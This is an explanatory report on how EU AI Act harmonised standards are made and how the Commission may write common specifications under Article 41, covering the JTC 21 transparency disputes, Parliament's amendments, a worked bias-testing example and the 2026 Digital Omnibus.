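The Commission's account of its role changed during the dispute. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for the content of standards or "the way in which they produce it". Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry that September and asked how this fitted with the 2016 ruling, which requires detailed monitoring by the Commission. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that responsibility and described its role before, during and after drafting as central.

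The Commission conceded less on disclosure. Corporate Europe Observatory had requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliation. The claim about affiliation is convincing, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standardisation body appointed an expert. The claim about agendas and minutes is less convincing, because five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on that platform. The department's answer depends on distinguishing between having access to a document and holding it.

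The Commission also argued that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, so it would have to refuse access unless there were an overriding public interest. This is a reasonable argument for draft standards, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell the finished text and many buyers could use a nearly final draft instead. It is much weaker for a list of employers, which is no substitute for a standard. Experts may have privacy concerns, but the committee could publish affiliations without names.

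The Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants in its 2024 ruling on public access, as the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, points out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standardisation organisations.

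The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that, on the main question, her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the Commission. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement of the decision two days later put this request for transparency in the headline.

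The suggestions do not bind the Commission and had drawn no known public response by 5 December. The Commission's one obvious means of acting on them is the standardisation request. It has already used its AI request to obtain six-monthly reports on participation, and could try to add a breakdown of experts by type of employer. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but they would be turning down work that gives their standards legal effect.

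### The proposal to replace the Standardisation Regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the Standardisation Regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would strengthen the duties of European and national standardisation organisations to ensure the effective participation and representation of SMEs, civil society, academia and public authorities. It also includes transparency and accountability requirements.

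The inclusion of national bodies could be the most useful part for Annex III organisations, because the current duty on those bodies covers only SMEs. A consumer group with a guaranteed place in its national committee would have a realistic chance of influencing that country's vote. The benefit depends on the wording, because an article may say only "encourage" where a news summary says "ensure". Recital 121 made the same change to Parliament's recital.

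The Commission's June 2025 evaluation of the current law records four difficulties described by Annex III organisations: long procedures, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. The organisations also said that patchy participation at national level reduces their influence in Europe. The proposal addresses national participation directly. It addresses long procedures indirectly, since the Commission expects to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness reports no vote or new money for Annex III organisations.

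Shorter procedures could help organisations that pay an expert for each year a committee sits, but they could also leave volunteers less time to read and answer drafts. The proposal carries a clearer risk elsewhere, because the Commission also wants to use more technical specifications from outside the European system, let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or specialised work, and allow interim documents to support conformity before the full standard is ready. If more work moves outside CEN and CENELEC, Annex III organisations will need rights there equivalent to those they have now.

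Some newcomers stand to gain from the same changes. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source technology, and expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. Many of these communities develop software in public and are used to more open records of who contributed what than JTC 21 offers.

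The proposal would also create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law. This follows from the Court's rulings and would help a women's organisation read the finished clause on bias, though it would not by itself reveal who drafted the clause.

Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Parliament had not adopted a position by early December 2026, and no MEP was known to have responded to the rules on participation. In its May 2023 resolution, Parliament was open to further reform, but voters have elected a new Parliament since.

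MEPs could use this law to strengthen Article 40 of the AI Act without amending it. Article 40(3) refers to Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the Standardisation Regulation, and when the EU replaces a regulation, references to the old one normally become references to the new one. Firmer duties on participation in the new law would then apply to AI standards too. They may come too late for the first set, but standards bodies revise their standards regularly.

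## When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications when rules on participation have not produced an adequate standard, for example because the standard is years late or leaves out a form of discrimination. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Commission officials draft them, and a committee of national government representatives votes on the draft.

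Common specifications are harder to ignore than standards because a company that doesn't follow one must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The AI Act is not the only law that gives the Commission this power. The Commission has sought it in several product laws because standards were late, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by National Board of Trade Sweden.

### What two committees wanted

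There is a good case for a broad power. The members of JTC 21 could agree on a lenient test for bias because many of them work for companies that would have to pass it. The Commission at least answers to Parliament, and governments can challenge its acts in court.

The opposing view is that the Commission would bypass the people who know the subject best. It can adopt a common specification without years of negotiation or a public enquiry. If the Commission could step in whenever it disliked a standard, companies would have less reason to pay engineers to work on one.

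Parliament's legal affairs committee, whose rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, accepted the broad power. Its *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) contains no amendment to Article 41. The committee concentrated on Article 40, where it wanted the standardisation organisations to show that they had made their best efforts on multi-stakeholder governance.

The industry committee, whose rapporteur was Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian EPP member, wanted the standards bodies to try first. Under Amendment 59 in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), the Commission could write its own rules to address a safety or rights concern only if the concern was "specific and pressing" and harmonised standards could not sufficiently address it.

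Yet the same committee saw common specifications as a way to protect people whom standards might overlook. In Amendment 11 it called on the Commission to adopt specifications on how companies should consider the impact on children when they manage risks. Amendment 58 would have required the Commission to report, before publishing a standard's reference, on whether the drafters had considered fundamental rights and whether the process had been open to stakeholders. That could have made common specifications less necessary, because the Commission would have had to look for gaps before the standard took effect.

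These opinions show that MEPs could want experts to write most of the rules and still want the Commission to write some. They are committee positions, so Voss and Maydell may personally have held different views.

### Three versions of Article 41

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | Standards do not exist, the Commission considers them insufficient, or there is a specific safety or rights concern | The standardisation organisations refuse the request or cause undue delay, or the standard falls short of the law or the request | The organisations refuse the request or miss the deadline, or the standard insufficiently addresses rights concerns or does not comply with the request |
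| Prior request for a standard | Not necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Effect of a published reference | No bar to acting | Bars action, unless the standard "must be revised" | Bars action, as does a reference expected within a reasonable period |
| Consultation | Expert groups under sectoral laws | The AI Office, the advisory forum, standardisation organisations, expert groups and other stakeholders, throughout drafting | The advisory forum |
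| Reasons | No specific duty | The Commission must justify its choice and explain any departure from the AI Office's opinion | The Commission must tell a committee of member states that it considers the conditions met |

In Amendment 441, Parliament deleted the Commission's broad power to write the rules itself. Amendment 442 would have let the Commission do so only if it met all of a set of conditions, so it would have had to request a standard and then show that the request had failed.

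Parliament's text was less clear about fundamental rights. Under the recital in Amendment 106, the Commission should be able to adopt common specifications when no relevant standard existed "or to address specific fundamental rights concerns", which sounds like a separate ground for acting. But in the article, Amendment 443 only required the Commission to address such concerns in specifications that already met the conditions of Amendment 442. The article would probably have prevailed over the recital.

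The final law resolves this by making weak protection of rights a separate ground. The European Commission's *Article 41* covers standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". This is broader than Parliament's closest ground, which required a standard to fall short of the law or the request. A standard could arguably satisfy the law and still treat a rights concern too briefly.

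Parliament's version was much better on consultation. Amendment 445 applied the objectives of Amendment 440, including balanced representation and effective participation, to the Commission's drafting. This duty might have been easier to enforce than the same duty on everyone in JTC 21, because a single institution would have been responsible. Amendment 106 also named civil society and the social partners among those to consult regularly.

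The advisory forum is the only body the final article requires the Commission to consult. ANEC's experts can propose wording in JTC 21, but if the Commission wrote the rules, ANEC would have no guaranteed place in the drafting. A common specification could therefore give consumers' representatives less influence over the text than a standard would, even if it protected consumers better.

Parliament also wanted the Commission to write one set of rules regardless of what the standards bodies did. Amendment 444 would have required common specifications on how companies measure and report the energy and resources that high-risk systems consume. The final Article 41 contains neither this duty nor the industry committee's proposal on children.

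### A published standard that misses discrimination

Suppose JTC 21 delivers a standard on bias testing on time, and the Commission publishes its reference. The standard requires companies that sell hiring software to compare men with women and older applicants with younger ones. Consumer groups then test a product that follows the standard, using equal numbers of applicants from four groups:

| | Women recommended | Men recommended |
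|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 20% | 40% |
| Younger applicants | 40% | 20% |

The product passes both comparisons because it recommends 30% of women and 30% of men, and 30% of older and 30% of younger applicants. But an older woman is half as likely to be recommended as an older man. The standard does not detect this because it has no test that combines age and sex.

Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have immediately found the standard insufficient, or pointed to a specific rights concern, and written a specification that required the missing comparison. Companies would then have had two conflicting texts, because the published standard would still have given them a presumption of conformity. The Commission would probably also have had to restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard.

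Under Parliament's amendments, the Commission could probably have acted too, but it would have had more to prove. It would have relied on the exception for "an existing standard that must be revised" and argued that the standard did not satisfy the Act's requirements on bias. CEN and CENELEC could have replied that the exception was meant for older standards, not for one they had just delivered. The amendment did not settle who decides when a standard must be revised.

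The consumer groups' figures fit the fundamental rights ground for Commission action almost perfectly, but the final law also requires that no reference to a standard covering the requirement has been published. The Commission therefore cannot act while such a reference stands. The final text states the problem more clearly than Parliament's did but offers less help once the standard has taken effect.

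If the groups produced their figures earlier, the Commission could refuse to publish the reference and, unless it expected a corrected standard within a reasonable period, write the test itself. This timetable would be hard for groups outside JTC 21 to meet, because they cannot see the working drafts and may have no product to test until companies start using the standard.

### The formal objection

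Once a standard's reference is in the Official Journal, the main remedy is a formal objection under Article 11 of the Standardisation Regulation. The consumer groups cannot raise one themselves, so they would have to persuade a majority of MEPs or a single government. A government that already doubted the standard would probably be easier to persuade.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Parliament or the member state sends the Commission a detailed explanation of how the standard falls short of the law.
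2. The Commission consults the committee for the law in question or, if there is none, experts in the field.
3. It proposes to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it, and a committee of member states votes on the proposal.
4. It informs the standardisation organisation of the decision and, if necessary, asks it to revise the standard.

Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. Until it does, companies can keep relying on the standard, although a rejected applicant may still be able to sue under anti-discrimination law.

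Withdrawal would remove the presumption of conformity from every company that follows the standard, even for parts that nobody criticised. A restriction would be more precise, because the Commission could exclude only the clause on bias tests, but neither decision would provide a better test.

The Commission could then turn to Article 41, but two of its conditions could still prevent action. The first is that no reference "has been published", which, read literally, could rule out action even after a withdrawal. A more sensible reading counts only references still in force, since otherwise one flawed standard could permanently block common specifications. The second is that no new reference is expected within a reasonable period, which the Act does not define. If CEN and CENELEC promised a corrected standard within a year, the Commission would probably have to wait.

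Parliament is in a weaker position when the Commission's own rules are flawed. Article 41 lets a member state, but not Parliament, complain that a common specification does not entirely meet the Act's requirements, and the Commission must then assess the complaint.

### What the Commission did when standards were late

CEN-CENELEC said the AI standards would be ready in 2026 instead of August 2025. This delay gave the Commission a reason to consider using Article 41. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission might provide "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready.

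On 15 October 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, that the Commission was not considering common specifications, its strongest alternative. Officials had told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources for them.

The law would also have been an obstacle. The missed deadlines appear to satisfy one of the grounds in Article 41. But the Commission still expected standards, so it would have struggled to argue that no reference to them was likely to be published within a reasonable period. Article 41 did not apply until 2 August 2026, although officials could have started drafting before then.

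The officials' explanation supports part of the case for leaving the work to experts. More than a hundred people had worked on the AI standards for years without finishing them, and a small team in Brussels could hardly have done their work in a few months. The explanation also means that the power to write the rules offers consumer groups little protection unless the Commission has staff who can use it.

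The Commission chose guidelines instead. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which cites documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv, the guidelines would be non-binding and would apply temporarily if standards remained unavailable. Commission slides published by the Council of the EU mention guidelines for the standards with the longest delays. Companies would get advice sooner, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission would not have to meet the conditions in Article 41, which include consulting the advisory forum, so it could in practice influence how companies test for bias while facing fewer formal checks itself.

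### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission also sought more time. In September 2025 one of its officials told MEPs that there would be no overall moratorium on the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act.

Under the proposal, the date the obligations started would have depended partly on the Commission deciding that companies had adequate support. The slides list harmonised standards, common specifications and guidelines as possible forms of support. The Commission could therefore have started the obligations without a complete set of standards. If it had not made that decision, they would have started in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

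Parliament's rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari of the EPP and Michael McNamara of Renew. Their first report made only minor changes to the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. A draft compromise from the European Parliament (2026), dated 11 March, cites 25 amendments beside the passage on the start date. Ten came from the EPP, nine from Renew, and the rest from the rapporteurs, The Left, the Greens, the Social Democrats and the European Conservatives and Reformists.

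MEPs' known proposals therefore concerned how long companies should wait for standards. No known amendment would have changed who writes the standards or when the Commission may write the rules itself. Such amendments may exist, because the numbering runs past 430.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

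The Omnibus made no known change to Articles 40 or 41. A month after the Omnibus entered into force, the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act still showed the 2024 wording of Article 41. This is reasonable but incomplete evidence, because the guide does not indicate whether it includes the Omnibus amendments, and Article 40 would need a separate check.

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications for high-risk systems on risk management and data quality, the requirements most relevant to biased hiring software. The first harmonised AI standard, EN 18286, does not remove this power, because it covers quality management, a subject on which Article 41 does not allow the Commission to write such specifications. By early December 2026, the Commission had adopted no known specifications on risk management or data quality.
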